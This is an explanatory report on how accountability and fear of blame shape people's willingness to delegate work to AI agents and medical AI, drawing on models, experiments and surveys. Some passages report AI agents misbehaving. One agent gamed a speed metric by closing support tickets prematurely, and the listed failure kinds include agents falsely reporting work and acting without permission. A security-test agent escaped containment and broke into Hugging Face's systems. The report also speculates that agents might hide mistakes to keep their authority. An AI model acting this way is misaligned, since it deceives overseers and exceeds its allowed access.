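# Accountability for AI failures and people's willingness to delegate tasks to AI

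## Delegating a task and answering for the result

Delegation means giving another person or a machine the authority to carry out a task or make a decision. Managers delegate to staff, and investors delegate to fund managers. Increasingly, people also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems with some freedom to choose how they pursue a goal through actions such as sending messages or making payments. The person or organisation that hands over the task is the delegator. The delegator usually stays involved, because if the work goes wrong, they are the obvious one to ask for an explanation or a refund.

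People may be less willing to delegate a task to AI if they expect to take the blame for its mistakes, and more willing if they expect to be able to blame the AI.

Suppose a customer-service employee at an online shop approves refunds as part of her job. The shop's policy allows a refund when a customer returns the goods within 30 days. She connects an AI agent, which the shop licenses from a software company, to the payment system. She explains the policy to it in a few sentences and lets it approve refunds by itself. Over the next week, it refunds several dozen customers who never returned anything.

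### Delegation and advice

If the agent had only recommended a decision on each claim and left the employee to carry it out, she would have been taking advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, distinguishes advice from delegation by how much control the user keeps. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define delegating to an agent as transferring the authority to execute a task. They add that the agent also gains considerable discretion over the method, since people instruct agents in ordinary language that leaves most details open. The employee's few sentences about 30 days do not specify what counts as a return, so in practice the agent decides whether it means a parcel on the warehouse shelf, a courier's scan of the label, or the customer's word.

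People can also delegate more than they meant to. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) treats any use of an agent that can act on external systems as delegation, whatever the user intended. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who tried a general-purpose agent mostly rated its work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their permission. One participant found it "scary" to see it send emails and change files. The regret was strongest in the email task, which also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others). Disappointment with the result may therefore explain some of the regret, although the students' complaints were about permission.

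Many people want an arrangement between delegating a task to AI and only taking its advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios, and their written answers favoured letting AI do much of a task while a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision. An approval step formally turns delegation back into advice, but the distinction is less clear in practice. An employee who approves two hundred refunds in an hour has probably not made a decision about many of them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they have the last word.

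### What it means to answer for something

The fullest account of accountability comes from public administration, where Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the last condition deliberately, because without a possible sanction the actor is only supplying information. By this standard, a shop does not make anyone accountable just by publishing a log of its AI agent's refunds. The sanction can be informal, such as public embarrassment.

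Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over the act and some awareness of what they were doing. Someone can be morally responsible for a wrong that nobody discovers, so there is no forum to answer to. Conversely, a minister may have to resign over the mistake of an official she has never met. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and a company can be liable even if none of its staff behaved badly. The employee in the refund case may have to explain the missing money to her manager although she did nothing blameworthy and has no legal duty to repay any of it.

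A full description of an accountability arrangement states "who must answer to whom for what" (Tetlock and Mellers, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*) and with what consequences. Here the employee answers to her manager, and the sanction might be anything from an awkward conversation to dismissal. She may also answer to other forums, such as the finance department, which cares about money lost, or a customer with a valid claim, who cares about how long it takes. Each forum applies its own criteria, and satisfying one can mean failing another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

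### Answering for the outcome or for the process

Under outcome accountability, people answer for results, so the employee answers for every wrongly paid refund, however careful she was. Under process accountability, people answer for how they handled the task, so her manager would ask whether it was reasonable to give the agent access to payments, whether she capped the amounts, and whether she checked a sample of its decisions. Most workplaces mix the two.

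Psychologists have studied accountability for both the process and the outcome of decisions for decades. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on when having to justify oneself improves judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes judgement worse. In the experiments reviewed in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), process accountability generally led to better judgement than outcome accountability. People who expected to explain their reasoning were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects, searched for information more thoroughly, and gave probability estimates that better matched how often things happened. The advantage depended on the task. In one set of experiments, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical problems but helped on problems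 that called for a more holistic judgement.

In an older experiment covered by that review, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants an explicit rule for a task involving probabilities. Those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use it. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for something better than the established procedure. But a rule that produces an answer is also a very simple machine, so the accountable participants were also less willing to delegate the decision to a machine.

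It is unclear how far the advantage of process accountability in laboratory studies carries over to workplaces. Patil and colleagues observe that participants in most of the process conditions did not know which procedure their evaluators favoured, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. In a company with a written procedure, employees are safest following it, whether or not it is a good one. The process groups also tended to get an interview about their thinking, which signals some respect, while some of the outcome groups got only a bonus for good results.

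Tetlock and Mellers describe both sides of the debate over outcome accountability. Critics say it is unfair because it punishes people for things they cannot control, and that it invites them to game the measure. When H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year, some managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the firm. Defenders reply that process accountability turns into a ritual in which everyone can show they followed the steps but nobody much cares whether the steps work.

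Delegating to an AI agent makes this tension worse. The employee controls the set-up but almost none of the individual decisions, so under an outcome standard she answers for dozens of results she did not choose. A process standard protects her if she can show that the set-up was sensible. It might also protect her when she delegates refunds to a bad agent, provided the company had approved that agent.

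### From the developer to the customer

The refund case involves four parties: the software company, or developer, which builds the AI system; the shop, or deployer, which uses it in a service; the employee, who decided to let it run unsupervised; and the customer. Suppose the accounts show the loss and the manager asks the employee about it. She could truthfully answer that she stated the policy correctly and the agent misapplied it. If the shop then complained to the developer, the developer's staff could truthfully reply that the instructions never defined a return and that the shop chose to let the agent pay without a second check.

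Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to work out who did what. A forum can get round it by treating the organisation as a single actor, or by starting at the top and letting the boss take the blame. It can also hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most defensible morally. It is also the one that needs the most information about who did what, which is what the refund case lacks. (Some philosophers argue that in cases like this there may be a responsibility gap, where harm seems to call for a responsible party but nobody meets the conditions for being one.)

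Customers mostly go after the company. The agent could equally have refused a valid claim or promised a refund that the policy does not allow. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade press article, reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. So the shop can expect to answer to the customer. When the employee decides whether to use the agent, she has to guess whether her manager will then hold her to account, and how severely.

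### How an AI delegate differs from a human one

A junior colleague who handles refunds has a wage and a reputation to protect, and knows when looking at a doubtful claim that they might be held responsible for a bad decision. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this pressure, which exists before anyone acts, is a large part of what makes delegation to people workable, and that AI agents lack it. Engineers can retrain an agent, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can fine, dismiss or shame it. It has no career at stake when it chooses an action, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

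This argument rests on how institutions work, not on experimental results. One natural objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable either; we hold its makers and operators responsible and still fly. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but replies that the organisation's liability has to be turned into limits and records before the agent acts, or it will matter only after the damage is done. He also allows that future systems might come to care about their own continued operation, in which case penalties could influence them. But he doubts that building such systems would be wise, since an agent that feared losing its authority might hide its mistakes.

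A human delegate may pursue their own aims instead of the delegator's, which economists call the principal–agent problem. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, although they note that models have shown signs of one in controlled tests. With AI, the more common problem is that designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system finds the loophole. Mittal and colleagues give an example from a user whose team measured an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A refund agent scored on speed could take an even easier shortcut by approving every request.

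Errors of this sort are hard to foresee and may be hard to spot afterwards. Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints from Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure, including ignoring an explicit instruction, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. They then showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users. The kinds of failure these users rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they judged scenarios rather than trying to catch real errors, so the ratings are weak evidence about detection and better evidence about what delegators worry about.

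DeBardeleben recounts a more dramatic case from July 2026, in which an agent in an internal OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, but people had told it to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

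Finally, the employee can ask a colleague what they were thinking, but the people who built the agent work for another company and know nothing about her shop's returns. The agent may also pass parts of the job to other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misunderstanding can spread down such a chain if no agent queries it.

### Two opposing predictions

All this supports two predictions about what accountability does to delegation, and they point in opposite directions.

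The first possibility is that accountability deters people from delegating. If the employee will be blamed for a wrong refund whether she or the AI agent approves it, delegating the task means losing control without avoiding any blame. She might keep the task even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does, because she can at least try to prevent her own.

The second is that accountability encourages delegation. If she expects her manager to accept "the system approved it" as an excuse, delegating gives her some protection from blame, and the more she fears blame, the more attractive delegating becomes. This is blame shifting, which means delegating, or pointing to the delegate, to bear less blame for a bad outcome.

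Both could be right in different workplaces, since they assume different things about who will be blamed. Two better-known tendencies can produce much the same behavior. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a human. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Neither requires any thought of blame. The employee might avoid the agent because she once saw it make a silly mistake, or approve its decisions without checking because she is busy. An experiment on accountability therefore has to vary who will answer for the result while holding the machine's performance fixed.

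The employee's decision to delegate depends on how much blame she expects, and her estimate may also be far off. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) cites earlier work in which people delegated choices to escape accountability. Yet in its first study, people who read about a morally bad outcome held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person.

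## How expected blame enters the choice to delegate

A simple comparison of costs shows how expected blame could decide whether the employee in the refund case delegates. Suppose she considers only what each claim costs her personally. If she handles the claim herself, the cost is

e + p_H × B_H

where e is her effort, p_H is the chance that she makes a mistake, and B_H is what the blame for that mistake would cost her. If she delegates the claim to the AI agent, the cost is

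v + p_A × B_A

where v is the effort of checking the agent's work, p_A is the chance that an error remains after the check, and B_A is what that error would cost her. She delegates if the second sum is smaller. This is a simplified illustration, and nobody at a refunds desk does this arithmetic. But it separates how often the agent gets things wrong from how much trouble she is in when it does.

Suppose her effort is 2, her chance of a mistake is 5%, and the blame for a mistake is 100. The last column of the table shows what each option costs the shop, assuming the shop pays for her time and loses 100 on every wrong refund, no matter who approved it.

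| Option | Cost to the employee | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| She handles the claim | 2 + 5% × 100 = 7 | 7 |
| Agent errs 3% of the time, equal blame | 3% × 100 = 3 | 3 |
| Agent errs 3% of the time, triple blame | 3% × 300 = 9 | 3 |
| Agent errs 10% of the time, half the blame | 10% × 50 = 5 | 10 |
| Checking cuts the agent's errors from 3% to 1%, triple blame | 2 + 1% × 300 = 5 | 3 |

An employee who errs 5% of the time would use an agent that errs 3% of the time if she expected equal blame for its mistakes and her own. She would refuse it if her manager would blame her three times as heavily for the agent's mistakes; the tipping point is about 2.3 times. She would use even an agent that errs 10% of the time if saying "the system approved it" would halve the blame.

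Checking the agent's work makes delegation worthwhile again, even at triple the blame. The check costs 2 per claim and removes two errors in every hundred claims, so it is worthwhile only if an agent error costs her more than 100. At half the blame she would not check, so leniency gives her more reason to delegate but less reason to check. Checking may reduce the blame as well as the errors. Medical Brief, a medical news site, reports that mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly for missing a brain bleed if he had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

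### The delegator's interest and everyone else's

The shop would always prefer the agent that errs 3% of the time. When triple blame deters the employee from delegating and she has no easy way to check, the shop pays 7 per claim instead of 3. When half the blame leads her to use the bad agent, it pays 10 instead of 7. Heavy blame does the shop no harm if she can check easily, because delegation costs the shop 3 whether or not she checks. Her calculation includes customers with valid claims only if their complaints reach her manager.

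Management researchers call a decision defensive when someone knowingly picks a second-best option for the organisation because it is safer for themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, and 17% said half or more. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and the researchers think they understate the problem. One of their examples is a kind of delegation, in which managers who have already made up their minds hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if things go wrong. In a later study of 315 managers at another large organisation, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave a first estimate of the opportunities lost to defensive decisions,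 at 10.8% of annual revenue.

Some formal work on when to delegate to AI leaves out personal blame. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) judges delegation by how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its objectives match the delegator's, and what kinds of problems it can reach and solve. By that standard, the 3% agent is a good choice if its objectives are close enough to the shop's, and the manager's temper is irrelevant. The standard is reasonable for deciding what the shop should want, but it predicts the employee's choice poorly because it ignores the blame the employee expects.

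The choice that is best for a platform may differ more from the choice that is best for society when the potential losses are more severe. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) finds this in a model of a platform that shares liability with its physicians.

### A model of physicians, an AI firm and liability

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026), the most detailed recent model of this kind, examines how liability for discriminatory algorithms affects a physician's use of AI and the AI that a firm chooses to build. The liability comes from a 2024 US rule that bars healthcare providers who take federal money from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds.

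The firm first chooses how accurate its AI will be for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. Accuracy is more expensive for the disadvantaged group because there is less data on that group. The firm earns a fee each time a physician uses the AI. The physician then sees a patient, forms a view about which of two treatments is right, and decides whether to consult the AI. The right treatment is worth b to the patient and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the physician consults the AI, the patient loses c, in money or discomfort, and the physician earns r. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the physician follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, she bears expected liability ℓ. She cares about the patient's health and gives weight θ to her own income and legal exposure.

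Without AI, she picks the treatment she thinks likelier to be right. Call her confidence in it m, which runs from 50% when she has no idea to 100% when she is certain. With AI of accuracy ρ, she is right with probability ρ. For a disadvantaged patient, the paper's conditions amount to using the AI when

ρb − c + θr − (1 − ρ)θℓ > mb

The liability term disappears for an advantaged patient. She therefore consults the AI only when she is unsure, and liability narrows the range of cases in which she consults it.

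The term (1 − ρ)θℓ is the chance of an AI error times its cost to the clinician, like p_A × B_A in the refund case. But the model has no matching term for the blame she would face for her own errors. If she chooses the wrong treatment without AI, she cares about the harm to the patient but faces no legal consequence, because Luan and colleagues leave out malpractice to isolate the discrimination rule. For any given AI, then, liability in this model can only discourage use.

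Formally, the AI only advises and the physician can overrule it, but in the model she never does. Luan and colleagues assume that the payment for using AI, weighted by how much she cares about it, is smaller than the cost to the patient (θr < c), so consulting the AI and then ignoring it would be a waste. In effect, she delegates the uncertain cases to the AI.

### How the AI firm responds

Luan and colleagues give a numerical example in which the right treatment is worth 2. With no liability, their formulas give an AI accuracy of 96% for advantaged patients, and the physician uses the AI in 82% of their cases. For disadvantaged patients, accuracy is 74% and the physician uses the AI in 38% of cases. If liability rose to about 0.37 and the AI stayed the same, that 38% would fall to 28%, even though the liability rule was meant to protect disadvantaged patients.

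However, the firm loses fees when physicians stop using its product, so it improves the AI for the group that brings the liability. In the example, this cancels almost all of the deterrence. Use for disadvantaged patients dips from 37.9% to 37.8% as liability rises to about 0.09, then climbs to 38.7%. When liability reaches about 0.37, the firm switches to an AI that is 84% accurate for both groups. Equal accuracy removes the liability in the model, and the physician then uses the AI in 57% of cases in each group. The switch makes the AI more accurate for disadvantaged patients and increases its use for them, but has the opposite effects for advantaged patients.

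Luan and colleagues chose these values to show that the dip can happen and did not estimate them from data. The dip also occurs only if the firm's fee is in a middle range. At higher fees, the firm responds so strongly that use rises from the start. At lower fees, the firm switches to equal accuracy, or gives up on disadvantaged patients, before use can recover. The actual rule also does not say that equal accuracy protects a physician from liability.

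Luan and colleagues also use the model to compare the physician's choice with the patient's interest. They call AI use appropriate if it matches what a physician who cared only about the patient would do. A physician who also considers her own interests overuses AI when the payment r exceeds her expected liability (1 − ρ)ℓ, and underuses it when the liability is larger. In a second example, a regulator who raises liability past 0.321 moves her from overusing AI for disadvantaged patients to underusing it. Above 0.402, the firm switches to equal accuracy, which removes the liability but not the payment, so she overuses AI again.

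When liability is low and the firm's fee is moderate, requiring the firm to provide equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off. Because accuracy for disadvantaged patients is expensive, the firm reaches equality mostly by making the AI less accurate for other patients. Meanwhile, physicians start using the AI for disadvantaged patients in cases where it adds little but still costs the patient something.

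A physician who openly consulted AI less often for Black patients would violate the same statute's ban on discrimination. Luan and colleagues therefore expect the effect to appear where it is hard to audit, such as how readily a clinician turns to the tool when a diagnosis is uncertain. So far this is only a prediction, and it would be hard to test for the same reason.

### When the AI's recommendation becomes evidence

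*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, models malpractice instead of discrimination. A physician chooses between a standard treatment plan and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. In the model, current law protects her if she prescribes the standard plan. If she prescribes the nonstandard plan and it harms the patient, she can be liable, and the AI's recommendation becomes evidence. It counts against her if the AI recommended the standard plan and helps her if the AI recommended the nonstandard one.

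Suppose she is almost sure that a patient needs the nonstandard plan. She can consult the AI, collect the payment for using it, and prescribe the nonstandard plan whatever it recommends. The danger is that the standard plan was right after all and the AI had recommended it. If α is the probability that the standard plan is right, r_AI the payment, and l_AI the amount by which the AI's recommendation raises or lowers her liability, she consults the AI and ignores it when

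α < (θr_AI − c) / ((2ρ − 1)θl_AI)

As a physician in the model grows more doubtful, consulting the AI becomes more likely to create evidence against her, so she stops consulting it. She starts again only when she is unsure enough to follow its advice. Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) that physicians in the model overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment."

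The formula also implies that she may use an AI less when it is more accurate, because a contrary recommendation is then stronger evidence against her. If accuracy ρ rises from 80% to 90%, then 2ρ − 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the range of cases in which she consults the AI and ignores it shrinks by a quarter. This decline doesn't hurt patients, since she would have ignored the recommendation anyway. But patients are worse off when she avoids the AI in cases where its advice would have helped. This can happen when the nonstandard plan pays her so little extra that she skips the AI to avoid a contrary recommendation and prescribes the standard plan, or when it pays so much extra that she prescribes it without asking.

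The physician in Luan and colleagues' newer model, unlike Dai and Singh's, never consults AI just to ignore it, mostly because the two models make different assumptions about payment. Dai and Singh allow the payment to matter more to the physician than the patient's cost, which Luan and colleagues rule out. When Dai and Singh make the payment small, their physician also consults AI only when she is unsure, and then follows it. Whether liability produces pointless consultations therefore depends heavily on how much insurers pay for AI. In Dai and Singh's model, an insurer can reduce these consultations by paying only when the physician follows the AI's recommendation.

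The legal rule also affects the choice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, an article on a radiology news site, reports an argument that under current law the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes instead that following the AI's recommendation appears legally safer. Dai and Singh also model a proposed rule under which a physician would be liable only if she departed from the AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. This rule reduces underuse for some patients and can increase it for others. The same is true of overuse, so neither this rule nor the current one is better for everyone.

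The refund employee could face the same problem if her agent only recommended decisions and her manager could read its log. Approving a claim against the agent's advice would look worse to her manager than approving it without consulting the agent.

### What the models leave out

In both models the physician knows how accurate the AI is. The employee has only a rough idea, and she has more to lose by underestimating its error rate than by overestimating it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI whose accuracy varies from task to task, starts with the rule that users delegate when the expected error is below a threshold. It then notes that users face liability and the burden of checking, and that one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. A cautious user in that model acts on a pessimistic estimate of the error. Suppose the employee thinks the agent errs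 about 3% of the time but plans for 8%. Her expected blame from delegating is then 8, even if she is blamed equally for the agent's errors and her own, so she keeps the task.

These models also omit guilt. The physicians in them care about their patients, but a wrong treatment bothers them equally whether they or the AI suggested it, and most people probably do not feel that way. People could also feel guilty about an error even when they are not blamed for it. Suppose every wrong refund adds 50 to the employee's loss through guilt, whoever approved it. In the half-blame case, her expected loss is now 9.5 if she handles the claim herself and 10 if she delegates, so she no longer uses the bad agent. She might still use it if delegating also reduced her guilt.

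The models also don't account for mistaken beliefs about blame. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that physicians were once thought safest rejecting nonstandard recommendations from AI, because jurors would distrust anyone who relied on a machine. In tests, mock jurors trusted AI more than this reasoning assumed. A physician who believed the old advice could have rejected useful help to avoid blame that jurors would not have assigned.

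People often cannot confidently guess how much blame they would face. In the interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), professionals weighed legal, professional and reputational consequences, and uncertainty about how these would apply was itself a reason to hold back. Some AI vendors offer to compensate law firms for losses caused by chatbot errors, which lowers the financial part of B_A but probably would not repair a lawyer's reputation.

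Finally, in both models, the physician decides whether to use AI. Many employees have no such freedom, or would be penalized for using it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. In the refund case, suppose the shop wants everyone to use the agent and the employee would lose 3 in her manager's goodwill by refusing. Handling a claim herself now leaves her 10 worse off, while delegating leaves her 9 worse off even at triple blame, so she delegates. If the shop orders her to use the agent, expected blame can affect only how carefully she checks, not whether she delegates.

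## When fear of blame makes people keep a task

If people compare the downsides of delegating a task with those of keeping it, an employee who expects extra blame for an AI agent's mistakes will keep a task that the agent could do better. One recent experiment comes close to testing this, but it did not vary who would be held accountable for errors. Most of the other evidence that fear of blame deters delegation comes from interviews and surveys, in which people explain what they do or predict what they would do.

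### A video call about AI use

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people in the US classify blurred images. In each of 50 rounds, participants picked one of 16 categories, such as bear, oven or truck, and then saw an AI model's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch. Almog told them, truthfully, that the model was right 85% of the time, and warned them that it might miss some images that look easy to a person. Participants earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct, so using the AI well gave them the best chance of earning the bonus.

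Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to find out whether they had won the bonus. Almog told a random half of them that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average participant's rate. They did not have to say anything on the call, and the review could not affect their pay. The caller was a stranger they had no reason to expect to meet again.

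Participants who expected the review used the AI less and did worse:

| | No review | Review | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% | −4.5 |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% | −6.9 |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | −2.7 |

Dividing the loss in accuracy by the fall in AI use gives about six correct answers lost for every ten switches the review discouraged. The two groups were about equally accurate before they saw the recommendations, and they spent similar amounts of time on the task, so the review does not seem to have made anyone try harder. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people expecting a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group. Those expecting a review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the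 AI (38 compared with 55), which suggests that some of them knew they were holding back.

The effect came mainly from participants who were not white. Their AI use fell by 9.6 points more than that of white participants, whose use barely changed. This comparison was exploratory and included about 80 minority participants, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

Almog describes the cause as an image concern, meaning discomfort about what another person will think even when nothing else depends on it. That is different from having to answer for errors. Both groups learned on the call whether their answer in the chosen round was right, and only the review of their AI use differed. Nobody had to justify an answer or face a penalty, so the call would not count as accountability under Bovens's definition. If the caller had reviewed each participant's wrong answers instead,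 AI use might have risen, because switching to the model's answer was usually the best way to avoid a wrong one. Participants also took advice one image at a time and could not hand over the whole job.

Employers do review how much their staff rely on AI, though. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), an administrator says that one English hospital trust logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it. The log is meant for investigating repeated errors, but staff may not see it that way. Almog points out that AI advice leaves a lasting record that is easy to audit, while a colleague's suggestion in a meeting usually does not. In the refund case, the employee might use the agent less simply because her manager can see how often she uses it.

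Reviews could also push people to follow AI advice more. Someone who rarely follows it may look resistant to new technology, and in a company that expects everyone to use AI, that could be more embarrassing than looking dependent on it. Almog mentions a study of child protection workers who did benefit from an AI tool. Their managers had encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, which may have removed some of the stigma.

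### What professionals say about liability

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* used interviews to study when professionals choose to use AI tools. The 16 interviewees worked in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, or had studied those fields closely. One of the four factors the researchers identified was the consequences for the professional. The others were the professional's background, their opinion of the tool, and its effects on other people.

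Some of the fears were about reputation. One interviewee said that judges hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. Another said that it was now "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work, which sounds like the discomfort in Almog's experiment. A public-sector interviewee explained why an AI's mistake might draw more blame than a person's. The interviewee said that people can usually justify a human error, for example by saying that someone skipped a check, but "if the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain."

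Others were thinking about lawsuits. An interviewee from medicine said that a physician who is liable for a patient and therefore pays for expensive insurance would not want instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away."

However, one comparison between professions suggests that liability alone does not determine whether people use AI. Journalists use it to search and organise large sets of documents, where a mistake might earn them a mild reprimand. Clinicians, who worry about malpractice claims, seldom use it to go through patient histories. These two cases fit the idea that liability deters people, but lawyers use AI even though they can face serious consequences if it misses a relevant document or if they give it confidential material. They believe it works well, and it makes their services cheaper for clients. Only two of the interviewees came from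 law, so this counterexample is useful but limited.

Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at one US health system, using hypothetical cases. The physicians saw legal risk both in following the AI and in overriding it. If a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, one said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Another imagined a physician who talks to a patient the AI has flagged as a suicide risk and wrongly judges that there is no immediate danger. The flag could then count against the physician, much as the AI's recommendation does in Dai and Singh's malpractice model. A physician who refused to have the tool would avoid both risks, but would still run the ordinary risk of misjudging a patient.

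*Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of fear of blame deterring people from relying on AI. None of the 22 health professionals interviewed knew of any Jordanian law on who is liable when clinical AI causes harm. Many said that until there were clear rules, they would protect themselves by sticking to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. One complained that it was unfair that clinicians would have to explain why they had ignored the AI if they overrode it and the patient did badly, but would still be responsible as the professional if the AI was wrong. Several wanted legal protection for clinicians who rely in good faith on a properly tested system.

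These people are predicting their own behaviour, and some have little or no experience of clinical AI. One general practitioner admitted they had never seen it in use. Some staff also may not have the choice. An intensive care nurse said it would be hard to challenge a doctor's order based on AI advice, because "Nurses carry risk but not authority."

People may use an AI tool even if they worry about being blamed for its mistakes. At the English hospital trust, Nouis and colleagues heard from a junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays and thought it was fantastic at spotting subtle nodules. The same doctor expected patients to blame the doctor rather than the system if the AI led to invasive tests that proved unnecessary. Of the 40 clinicians, developers and administrators in the study, 28 said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought responsibility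 should partly be shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people therefore held both views. They seem to have accepted that clinicians should be primarily responsible, but not solely.

### Four surveys that disagree

Interviews show what people worry about but not how common the worry is. Surveys of colonoscopy providers should help, because they concern a specific, widely tested system that marks possible polyps on the live video while the physician decides what to do about them. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 surveys of 1,538 providers, mostly gastroenterologists and trainees. About 80% were interested in using AI.

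Four of the surveys reported concern about who is accountable for a misdiagnosis, and 132 of their 275 respondents raised it. The results varied widely between surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Concerned about accountability |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2020–21 | 104 | 85% |
| Netherlands, 2020–21 | 80 | 35% |
| UK, 2021 | 75 | 19% |
| US, 2021–22 | 16 | 12% |

Of all respondents combined, 48% were worried about accountability, but the pooled estimate is 38%. Pooling gives less weight to the first survey, which was the largest and included two thirds of the worried respondents. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled estimate runs from 9% to 73%, so accountability could concern a small minority of providers or most of them.

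Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggest some reasons for the spread. The first UK survey drew on academic and referral centres, while the Dutch one covered a range of hospitals. The two UK surveys had similar shares of senior staff, but 77% of respondents in the less worried group were familiar with AI, compared with 28% in the other. This last comparison is weak because the 28% had attended formal teaching or courses on AI, which is a more demanding test than familiarity. Most of the questionnaires had not been validated, and differences in wording could account for much of the gap, but four surveys are too few to tell.

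In three surveys, a pooled 23% of providers (interval 12% to 37%) said medicolegal issues made them hesitant to bring AI into their practice. More people seem to be concerned about accountability than are hesitant to use AI because of legal worries, although partly different groups answered the two questions.

At the US hospital in the table, physicians had access to the system throughout the study but switched it on in only 542 of 1,041 colonoscopies. Only two of the 16 physicians surveyed beforehand had raised accountability as a concern. Afterwards, 82% of those who had used the system complained of too many false alarms, and 59% found it distracting. The follow-up survey left out physicians who never switched it on, so their reasons are unknown. Still, fear of liability probably doesn't explain why physicians left the system off so often.

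### Patients who want a named physician

Physicians may also keep a task because their patients expect a person to answer for it. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. About 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it used in their own. Another 45% were unsure and 10% were against it.

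The researchers asked the 28 unsure or unwilling patients to rate nine possible concerns. Accountability and error was a high concern for 48% of them, second only to the loss of human connection at 52%, a difference of about one person. The patients who were happy to have AI used did not get these questions. They may have worried about accountability just as much, so the survey cannot show that this concern made the others hesitate.

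In follow-up interviews with 16 patients, the demand for a responsible person was more explicit. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Patients were also more willing to accept a physician's mistake than an AI's, which Koshmanova and colleagues connect with a physician's ability to explain a decision and remain responsible for it. Not every patient who wanted a named physician also wanted to know about the software, and one said he doesn't ask a plumber which tools the plumber uses.

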